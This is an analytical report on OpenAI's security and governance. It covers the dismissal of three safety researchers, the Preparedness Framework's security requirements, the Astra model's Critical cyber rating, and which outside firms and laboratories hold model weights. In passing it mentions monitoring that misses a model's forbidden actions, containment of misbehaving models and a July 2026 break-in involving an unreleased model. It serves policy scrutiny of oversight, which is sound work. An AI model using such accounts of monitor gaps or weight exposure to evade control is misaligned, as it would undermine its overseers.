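In their letter to the committee and two other oversight groups, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. They said he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to the letter, Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but IT did not. Her inbox and the executive's appeared as one on her screen, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

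If Wang's account is right, the episode points to a flaw in OpenAI's access controls as well as a possible breach by her. AccessManager ends a researcher's access to weights after a set period, but access to an executive's email apparently had no such limit and lasted until somebody in IT acted on a request. This failure of least privilege was in ordinary office software, as was the 2023 forum breach.

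OpenAI rejected the researchers' account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but OpenAI did not say which rules each person had broken. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation in its comments to Forlini.

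That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak and Balesni say they heard, and with the Journal's first report. The three say they did not tell the media about their firing, so the Journal probably got the explanation about an outside safety group from somebody else who knew OpenAI's reasoning. Both accounts could still be partly true, since OpenAI may have had several complaints and mentioned only one in each meeting.

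Another suspicion concerned a leak to the press. On 1 September, The Information reported on a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concern that it made the model harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues, who deny being the source, said the article had damaged their work on limiting such designs. They also said that a rumour was circulating about a leaked board-level memo, and that OpenAI had never raised it with them. Later in October, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) linked the dismissals to conversations on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An employer can't monitor Signal from its own servers as it can company email, so a security team could object to staff discussing an incident there, even with someone entitled to hear about it.

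The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off. It did not, and in November it chose METR as one of its embedded outside assessors, but this does not settle whether OpenAI treated the three fairly. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private, but its silence leaves outsiders unable to check the accusation and other employees guessing what the offence was. OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, which The Information reported in April 2024, left the same uncertainty.

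### Raising a concern without leaking

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, five months after it dropped the exit agreements that had barred former staff from criticising it. Employees can take a concern to a manager, to the legal or human resources departments, or to a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. It also says that confidentiality agreements do not prevent staff from reporting possible legal violations to government agencies.

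California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, added legal protection for staff whose work concerns the most serious AI risks. They can report a grave danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone responsible inside the company, and the company may not punish them for it.

An employee might discover that a monitoring system misses a third of a model's forbidden actions. If she tells her manager, the hotline or the attorney general, the policy or the law covers her. Neither clearly covers her if she sends the evidence to a friend at METR. If OpenAI has assigned her to work with METR, sending it may be her job, but she then depends on what OpenAI has told her about what she may share and how. The October dispute is of this last kind. Korbak and Balesni described what they had done as work that OpenAI had asked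 for or supported, rather than as whistleblowing. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still inventing the rules during the investigation in which that work took place.

The policy does little for people in that position. Written rules for outside contacts would do more if they listed which organisations staff may talk to, what material they may share, on which systems, and who approves exceptions. An investigator could then check a message against the rules instead of a general expectation of trust, and an employee could do the same before sending it. The three researchers asked OpenAI for such clear rules. According to NPR, an unnamed OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

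Some evidence supports that claim. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of a public petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Wang had coined the petition's central term, "pacing", but none of the three has said they were dismissed because of the petition. OpenAI seems to tolerate open disagreement about policy much better than informal sharing of internal material. That distinction may not reassure employees, because a specific safety concern usually depends on internal material.

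OpenAI's monitoring software looks for unusual activity but cannot determine the motive. An employee preparing a complaint may open documents outside their usual work, save copies and contact people they have never written to before, just as a thief would. Access logs could also help identify someone who uses the anonymous hotline. If a report quotes a document that only six people have opened, the logs narrow the search to those six. OpenAI could forbid its leak investigators from using the logs to identify people who report concerns, and have someone outside the security team enforce the ban, but it has not said whether it does either.

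## What security does the Preparedness Framework require, and when?

The Preparedness Framework ties security to capability, so a model that could help someone build a weapon should get stronger protection than one that can only draft emails. OpenAI's rules for staff and storage, by contrast, apply whatever a model can do. OpenAI (2023) released the first version of the framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023. OpenAI released Version 2 on 15 April 2025 and was still using it when it rated its Astra model in September 2026.

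In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, once without its safeguards and once with them. Only the rating without safeguards would determine how much security the model needed. This makes sense because most safeguards stop working once a model is stolen. OpenAI dropped the double rating in 2025 but still bases security requirements on what a model can do.

### What changed between the two versions

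The beta Preparedness Framework covered security in a short passage headed "Asset Protection". OpenAI promised to harden its security so that nobody could get around its safeguards by stealing the model, and gave three examples of what this "might require". In 2025, it replaced the examples with 16 practices that it "will require" for models that reach High capability.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
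|---|---|---|
| What to protect | Model weights and algorithmic secrets, both named | "Systems and data" |
| Who gets access | A "limited nameset of people", with immediate effect | People whose job requires it, with regular reviews |
| Approval | A "strict approval process" | "May require additional approvals" |
| Where a model runs | Restricted environments only | Network segmentation and workload isolation |
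| Logging in | Nothing specific | Multi-factor login on company-managed devices |
| Software and suppliers | Nothing specific | Code analysis, security reviews, vetting of suppliers |
| Responding to attacks | Higher priority for information security | Staff on call around the clock, patching, simulated attacks |
| Outside checks | Audits of capability tests | Audits of security controls, with public summaries |
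| Emergency practice | Safety drills, ideally every year | Drills "deprioritized" in favour of continuous testing |

An auditor could check several of the 2025 entries, including whether employees log in from managed devices and whether someone is on call overnight. Others are general enough to apply to almost any large company, such as the promise to "embrace Zero Trust principles", which means checking every request even when it comes from inside the network. OpenAI also wrote that its practices "align with" general standards, including a US government catalogue of security controls and the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. It acknowledged that security standards specific to AI were still "nascent".

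The protection of weights became vaguer in the 2025 list, which does not mention "weights" or "exfiltration", although "systems and data" presumably includes model files. The list also no longer mentions algorithmic secrets. A rule that grants access by job function could admit hundreds of researchers at a company where many people work on the newest model, whereas the people on a list of names can be counted.

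An earlier idea was to make a model available only in restricted environments, where staff could run it under strong technical controls. Parts of it survive in the 2025 entry on isolation and in a separate list of safeguards against models that misbehave. The drills were meant to rehearse fast-moving emergencies, including how the company would respond under commercial pressure. A drill might have shown that the rules on who can stop a run were unclear before the July 2026 break-in exposed the problem.

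OpenAI also weakened the list by calling the appendix that contains it "illustrative" and telling readers not to treat the appendix as definitive. This seems inconsistent with "We will require". OpenAI most likely means that the 16 practices are a minimum, to which it may add. But the warning would make it harder to show that the company had broken its own policy by leaving out one of the practices.

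### When the requirement starts

The Framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, a High model could help someone with basic training make a known pathogen, while a Critical one could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

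According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The Framework itself makes an exception for security, requiring "appropriate security controls" for High models "as they are developed". A thief can steal weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before release.

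| Rating | Security | Other safeguards specific to the area |
|---|---|---|
| High in biology or chemistry | High standard | Against misuse, before release |
| High in cybersecurity | High standard | Against misuse, before release, and against a misbehaving model, for large-scale internal use |
| High in self-improvement | High standard | None |
| Critical in any area | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | The same |

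At the High level for self-improvement, security is the only requirement specific to that area. This is probably because the main danger of a model that speeds up AI research comes from who has it, and a thief could use it to build better models.

The cybersecurity row requires safeguards against the model itself only when many people inside the company use it. Only a few staff used the unreleased model behind most of the July 2026 break-in, so OpenAI could have read the requirement as not covering that model.

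The timing also depends on OpenAI knowing what a model can do. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. In version 2, it promised to test before each deployment, but during development only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk. A model could therefore cross a threshold weeks before a test showed it, and its weights would still have the old protection during that time. OpenAI reduces this gap by starting work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. Since December 2025, it has also planned as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

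### Who decides, and what rivals can change

The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend a release, ask for more tests, or ask for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms. OpenAI added that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning leaders may decide without it. The board can reverse a decision.

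The same person is therefore responsible for OpenAI's commercial results and for judging whether its security is good enough. That was also true under the 2023 beta, but the board was to receive more information by default. A dedicated team was to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board, and the board would receive documents on decisions without having to ask. Version 2 has no monthly report, but the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports.

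Version 2 also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger. The Framework elsewhere counts security controls as safeguards, so this provision probably covers the protection of model weights too.

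There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, a terrorist can download that model and would gain no new ability by stealing an equally capable one from OpenAI. Heavy spending on guarding OpenAI's model would then mainly protect the company's business. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is more capable than the public one.

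The requirement to have stronger security than the rival is weak in this example, because a company that publishes its weights has no protection against theft, and almost any security measure would be stronger. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI decides whether the change meets it. Other companies' models can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause, since the advisory group considers the existing risk from them when it judges whether a release is safe. OpenAI does not have to announce that it has taken this risk into account.

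### The first High ratings

ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). The rating in July 2025 was a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. (A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model.)

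The rating still changed OpenAI's safety argument. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs that site to track AI companies' safety practices, described the safeguards as "load-bearing" for the first time. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they were not capable enough to be very dangerous, but now it was arguing that a possibly dangerous model was safe because of its safeguards. Under the Framework, those safeguards had to include the High security standard.

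OpenAI covered security in two short paragraphs of the system card. It said it protects the weights through "a combination of access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring", with "purpose-built detections and controls" against exfiltration. It also named security programmes for detection and response, threat intelligence, and insider risk. The mention of an insider-risk programme is the clearest confirmation that the one OpenAI promised the White House in 2023 exists, and it came ten months before the Frontier Governance Framework.

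In that passage OpenAI did not mention the High standard or go through the 16 practices, so readers cannot tell whether it had checked its security against the list. OpenAI later wrote that it had deployed additional security controls as its models approached High in biology in June 2025, but it did not identify any of them as new in the card.

The card is much more informative about misuse than about theft. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous biological information out of the product. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of request, and OpenAI said it had fixed all of them. The passage on theft includes no results from attempts to steal the weights.

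OpenAI gave the same biological rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5, again as a precaution. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it later wrote that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. It listed better refusals, software that detects abuse, and work to disrupt attackers who use its products. These improvements make it harder to misuse a model through OpenAI's service, but most would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

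### Astra and the Critical rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a system given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stricter controls for its more capable models, including stronger protection for weights, isolated test environments, and restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI wrote that it was "implementing" these controls, so some were not yet in place. It paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements.

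On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have already seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recent serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, led by experts, it broke through a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

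Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own tests used a hardened browser and operating system, so the findings conflict only if both companies mean the same thing by "hardened".

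The 2025 wording may also have helped Astra qualify as Critical. In the beta, a Critical model had to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a lower threshold that requires stronger protection sooner. The other way to qualify, through novel attacks, stayed the same.

The Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training and a significant number of other Astra workloads, but let work continue where it met the new requirements. OpenAI could reasonably argue that those requirements were the Critical standard the Framework calls for. On 18 August it wrote that it had defined stronger rules for isolating research workloads and testing their boundaries, and that it required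 the "strictest level" for Astra.

However, OpenAI has not published a document that it calls the Critical standard. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected, but did not promise, to update the Framework before any of its models reached Critical. That update would have let outsiders compare OpenAI's conduct with rules it had set in advance, but the company was still writing the rules when it already had the model.

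Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again has two paragraphs headed "Security Controls". The first closely resembles the July 2025 text, listing access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress restrictions, monitoring and the same three security programmes. In the second, which is new, OpenAI wrote that it had isolated higher-risk research work more strictly, so that taking over one workload should not open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also wrote that it tests its sandboxes continuously.

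Most of what OpenAI added to this passage between its first High model and its first Critical one therefore concerns containing models. The main addition on weights is a sentence elsewhere in the card about "encryption and enhanced access controls" for Astra's checkpoints. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the steps taken for Astra and similar models.

OpenAI has not explained what was new about the encryption, since it had already claimed in May that it encrypted unreleased weights in storage. The earlier claim may have referred to the encryption that cloud companies apply automatically to stored files. This protects against someone who steals a disk, but the storage service decrypts the files for anyone with permission to read them. If OpenAI then added separate keys for Astra's checkpoints, a thief would need both the permission and the key.

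OpenAI built the safeguards described in the card around misuse of Astra by malicious people and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. It monitors conversations, bans accounts and, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported, restricts the strongest cyber abilities. Security controls are the main barrier against theft, but the card covers them in two paragraphs, while also describing at least 200,000 GPU-hours of automated attempts to get around Astra's refusals and filters.

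OpenAI said the safeguards section summarizes an internal report containing details that could help attackers. The advisory group and company leaders relied on that report when they approved the release, so they may have seen much stronger evidence about theft than the public has.

Later that month OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High in cybersecurity and biology. It gave them the safeguards it had described for the GPT-5.6 models.

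### What Californian and European rules add

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework voluntarily and can change it. The company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 exists to meet legal requirements, but when OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The Governance Framework's security section describes a company-wide programme to protect model weights, training data and customer data. It then has four entries, on unreleased weights, interface access to them, insider threats, and security assurance. The entry on weights also covers the sites that host the models, which have access controls and inspections.

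The security section does not require stronger protection for more capable models. OpenAI sorts cyber risks into three tiers, and its descriptions of the upper two closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the four security entries are the same for every tier. The Governance Framework does cover smaller disasters, since it defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

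California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework like the Preparedness Framework. It must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

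This gives OpenAI's promise of multi-party approval some legal force. If a single manager could routinely approve access to unreleased weights, the attorney general might have a case. OpenAI would probably reply that it listed multi-party approval only as an example of its access controls. The Act does not say how strong the controls must be, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak security. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company of OpenAI's size.

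The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity protection for the most capable general-purpose models and for the physical infrastructure that holds them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI's four security entries follow the headings of the Code's appendix on security, which explains the odd phrase "interface access to model parameters". Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, much more than in California. The European Commission's power to impose them was due to begin in August 2026.

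The Code also asks companies to state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI's published document does not name these attackers, but OpenAI describes it as a public summary for the purposes of the Code. The fuller version, which the Code requires companies to show the EU's AI Office, may name them.

OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible in the EU. OpenAI promised to review the Governance Framework at least once a year and to write a plan for fixing any failure to follow the Code. It did not promise such a plan for failures under Californian law.

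### A standard without a named attacker

Stein-Perlman thought the April 2025 version was better than the beta. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he praised it for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and for addressing models that misbehave while the company uses them internally. The break-in 15 months later supports his view that this risk is important. But he also called the document "underspecified and totally inadequate". His main complaint about the safeguards was that OpenAI did not set a "level of assurance", so the Framework "isn't much of a commitment".

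A level of security assurance would normally specify which attackers the controls have to stop. Multi-factor login will usually defeat a hacker who has bought a password, but not an intelligence service that has recruited an administrator. OpenAI wrote that its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers both. Two auditors could therefore apply the text to the same controls and disagree about whether they met the High standard.

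OpenAI was more precise about its safeguards against misuse and misbehaving models. It set out possible ways to test each kind of protection, such as measuring how much effort attackers need to succeed, but the security list has nothing comparable. The list does require that security findings and key measurements from audits be "summarized publicly", which would partly meet the criticism. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a summary. The closest thing is its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, which it wrote because its controls had failed.

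In the forum copy of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman was fairly relaxed about misuse of models that people access through a company's service, because the company can withdraw a model once it notices the harm. It can't withdraw a stolen copy, so his reasoning implies that a missing security standard matters more than a missing misuse standard.

The Framework requires OpenAI to keep detailed models of who might attack and how, so its staff may have named the attackers internally. Publishing the weaknesses they found would help thieves, but OpenAI could publicly name the kind of attacker without revealing any weakness. If it said that its controls should stop criminal gangs but might not stop a determined state, states would learn little they did not already assume.

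OpenAI also continues to commission tests. On 2 November 2026 it announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use its models to "challenge our defenses" and find weaknesses. The announcement quotes Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI, but his praise is weak evidence because he is a business partner. Even a short public account from OpenAI of what Cathedral tried and how far it got would be the first real evidence of how well the controls withstand an outside attack.

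### Has the promised rewrite appeared?

The rewrite that OpenAI promised on 18 August 2026 is meant to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Axios attributed the rewrite to models reaching thresholds that OpenAI had imagined mostly in 2023.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. It released Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna under the April 2025 text. In that text, OpenAI promised to review the Framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, but it has not announced the result of one.

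On 18 November OpenAI published a post on managing risk "from training to deployment". It describes containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse after release. That is roughly the scope OpenAI promised for the new Framework, so its practice seems to have moved ahead of its written policy. For a Critical model, the Framework still only requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified a standard.

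## Which outside organisations hold or run OpenAI's models?

OpenAI wrote the security practices in its Preparedness Framework for its own staff and systems, but it trains and runs its models largely on computers that belong to other companies. At least one of its closed models also sits in a US government laboratory. (OpenAI publishes the weights of some other models for anyone to download, and those need no protection against theft.)

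An outside organisation can come into contact with the weights as a landlord, an operator or a holder. A landlord rents out machines on which OpenAI installs its own software and decides who may log in. The weights are on the landlord's premises whenever a model runs there, but the landlord's staff have no reason to open them. An operator runs the model itself and passes the answers to its own users, so its engineers control the servers that load the weights. A holder has a copy of the files and could keep using it if OpenAI withdrew. Most operators are also holders. A contract can also grant legal rights to a model, whether or not OpenAI hands over the files.

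### Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which helps to maintain the American nuclear arsenal, is the clearest example of an outside organisation holding an OpenAI model. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that OpenAI and Microsoft would put a reasoning model on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. Researchers from Los Alamos would share it with colleagues from two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

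Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. The reporter visited the laboratory in January 2026, so he must have heard about the delivery afterwards. Vox also disclosed that its publisher has a partnership agreement with OpenAI. There is little reason to doubt that the laboratory was running o3, though, because it announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running the model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

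Armed guards protected the disk on the road, but OpenAI has not said whether it also encrypted the files, which would have made them useless to a thief without the key. Carrying the weights kept them off every network between San Francisco and New Mexico, and it would soon have been the only way to deliver them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) reported on 15 May that Venado was moving to a classified network.

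The date of that move is slightly uncertain. The laboratory wrote in its August announcement that Venado had moved "earlier this year", while Vox dates the move to August. If Vox is right, o3 spent about three months on a machine that scientists were using for ordinary research before the machine moved behind the stricter barrier.

Venado is now on a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, according to Vox. A hacker abroad therefore can't reach it with a stolen password, and a thief would need help from someone inside. The scientists who use o3 send it questions from their desktop computers, so they receive answers, not the model's files. But Venado has to keep usable weights in memory to run the model, and a supercomputer's administrators can ordinarily read its memory.

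Those administrators presumably hold security clearances, which involve much more thorough checks than a private employer can make. But clearances can fail, as they did with Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos during the Second World War who passed the design of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said publicly who approves access to the weight files. The laboratory controls the building, the network and the machine, so it probably controls the files in practice too. OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. That gives OpenAI some say in what the scientists do with the model, but the review does not cover who can copy it.

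OpenAI also gave up most of its ability to intervene remotely. It can't monitor prompts on a network it can't reach, and its Control Room system stops models only on the company's own machines. To shut down the copy on Venado, OpenAI would have to ask the laboratory to do it or send someone.

The loss of o3 would do limited harm today, because OpenAI released the model to customers in April 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced it. But the arrangement may have grown. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) states that the company had deployed "advanced reasoning models", in the plural, on Venado. Vox reported that the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for AI, Mission and Vision, for the summer of 2026. Nobody has said publicly whether these machines run OpenAI's models.

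A lack of published controls at a weapons laboratory is weak evidence that none exist. When van der Weij posted extracts from the Vox article on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that they expected most of the relevant information to be classified.

### Microsoft

Microsoft provides computing infrastructure to OpenAI and also holds and runs OpenAI's models itself. The research environment OpenAI described in June 2024 ran entirely on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. It tells customers that it hosts these models in its own Azure environment and that they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates.

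This arrangement protects customers' privacy, because OpenAI never sees their prompts. It also means Microsoft runs its own copies of the weights. OpenAI's account bans and searches for distillation don't cover Foundry customers, so OpenAI depends on Microsoft to notice when one is collecting answers to train a rival model.

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published a summary. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would include models built after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its rights to research would end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI defined research as the confidential methods it uses to develop models. The contract therefore gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, which are much of what an industrial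 spy would look for.

Journalists read the summary's short passage on weights in opposite ways. OpenAI wrote that the research category includes models intended only for internal use or research. "Beyond that", the category does not include weights or model architecture, and Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP [intellectual property] rights". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that Microsoft would not have the weights of any model considered research, but would keep its rights to those of production models until 2032. The Decoder took it to mean that weights were an exception to the earlier end date, so Microsoft still had rights to them.

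OpenAI's wording fits The Decoder's reading better than Fortune's. The summary divides OpenAI's technology into two groups, and Microsoft's rights to each end on a different date. Under both readings, Microsoft has rights to the weights of publicly sold models through 2032. The readings differ over models that OpenAI never means to release. Read literally, the summary puts the whole of such a model in the research group, which would give Microsoft rights to it until 2030 at the latest. Fortune's reading would require the exclusion of weights to apply to internal models too, which the words "beyond that" seem to rule out. The contract itself may be clearer than the summary.

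OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the July 2026 break-in, so Microsoft may have had a right to it if the October terms still applied. But there is no public evidence that Microsoft had a copy.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. It did not mention Microsoft's rights to research, so these probably continue as before. OpenAI's products will "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

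That last term implies that the weights of each new model normally reach Azure by the day of its release. OpenAI has not said whether the extra encryption and access controls it reported for Astra's checkpoints cover any copies that Microsoft runs.

Microsoft has a strong financial reason to guard the weights, because its stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. But it is also a rival. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report, and the October 2025 terms allow Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners.

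Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that access to OpenAI's technology was central to the decision to invest. Piedmont Exedra, a local California news site, reported that Microsoft's investments also gave it the right to embed 20 full-time employees at OpenAI. People who work beside OpenAI's researchers can learn its methods without opening a weight file. They would be entitled to that knowledge, but each would add to the number of people a foreign intelligence service could approach.

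### Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google

Until October 2025 Microsoft had a right of first refusal when OpenAI needed more computing power. OpenAI has since made large commitments to other providers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, listed OpenAI's commitments as of 28 April as $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure, $138 billion to Amazon Web Services (AWS), and $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Azure's share of the total for these four is about 35%. These are promises to buy over many years, so they show that Azure will host a shrinking part of OpenAI's work, but not where the weights are now.

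Oracle's role is mainly to rent out machines. It supplies those at the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI reported in July 2025 that it had begun training and running models there, partly for research on its next generation of models. The weights of unreleased models were therefore probably in the memory of Oracle's machines by then.

OpenAI does not appear to have published as much detail about its security at Abilene as it did about Azure in 2024. Several of the 2024 controls were Microsoft products, including the login service and the private links to storage. OpenAI could achieve the same results on Oracle's cloud with other tools, but would have to build and test each control again.

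CoreWeave and Google also supply capacity to OpenAI, according to Tech Newsday. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Google Cloud and AWS before the April change. There is no public sign that CoreWeave does more than rent out machines.

Amazon's role has changed the most. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, according to index.vn, a Vietnamese news site. The two contract figures add up to PitchBook's total of $138 billion. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses.

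At that point Amazon could sell access to Frontier without running it. The same day, Microsoft stated that Frontier would stay on Azure. *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal* quotes the statement, in which Microsoft also insisted that any "stateless" calls to OpenAI's models arising from the Amazon partnership "would be hosted on Azure". A stateless call is a request that the server answers without remembering earlier ones. Amazon would have brought in the customers, while Microsoft would have kept the weights used to answer those calls.

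The April amendment removed that restriction. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS would offer OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its service for using models from many developers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Ends Microsoft’s Exclusivity as Musk’s Lawsuit Goes to Trial*. If Bedrock handles them as Foundry does, Amazon runs its own copies. OpenAI could instead run the models itself on machines it rents from Amazon, in which case Amazon would remain a supplier of machines that also sells access to the models. The companies' announcements do not make clear which arrangement applies.

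The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that Google Cloud and Oracle are now also allowed to offer the models directly, though they may not have done so.

| Organisation | Landlord | Operator | Holder of closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, through Foundry | Yes, with a licence through 2032 |
| Oracle | Yes, including at Stargate | Allowed since April 2026 | Not disclosed |
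| CoreWeave | Yes | No public sign | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | Yes | Announced for Bedrock | Not disclosed |
| Google Cloud | Yes | Allowed since April 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Los Alamos | No | Yes, for three laboratories | Yes, at least o3 |

Microsoft's exclusive rights had the accidental security benefit of limiting how many companies could run OpenAI's best models for their own customers. If each host had a 1% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief, independently of the others, the yearly risk of at least one theft would be 1% with one host and almost 5% with five. The real chances are unknown, and a very careful new host would add less risk than a careless one. OpenAI could also limit the increase by giving some hosts only its older models.

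### The promise to other governments

Through OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, OpenAI helps foreign governments build data centres and adopt its models. The programme's security paper, about two pages long, names no host or country. In it, OpenAI promised to "maintain explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models, intellectual property and internal systems, and said "no individual or entity" would get that access without OpenAI's approval.

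The paper does not mention weights, although "models" and "intellectual property" must include them. Its wording, taken literally, would also cover someone asking ChatGPT a question, which OpenAI can't have meant.

The promise about approval is compatible with Microsoft's position if OpenAI approves whole organisations. In that case, OpenAI approved Microsoft by signing the contract, and Microsoft decides which of its engineers can reach the servers, which is a much weaker protection than approving each engineer. The promise of oversight is harder to reconcile with Foundry, where the models run in an environment that does not interact with OpenAI's services. OpenAI wrote the paper for the governments in one programme and may not have intended it to cover Microsoft, but it put no such limit on the words "no individual or entity".

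The same difficulty arises at Los Alamos. An OpenAI employee who delivers the weights in person has certainly approved the delivery, but to oversee the laboratory's administrators continuously, OpenAI would need to receive logs from a classified machine or keep cleared staff there. Both are possible, but OpenAI hasn't announced plans for either.

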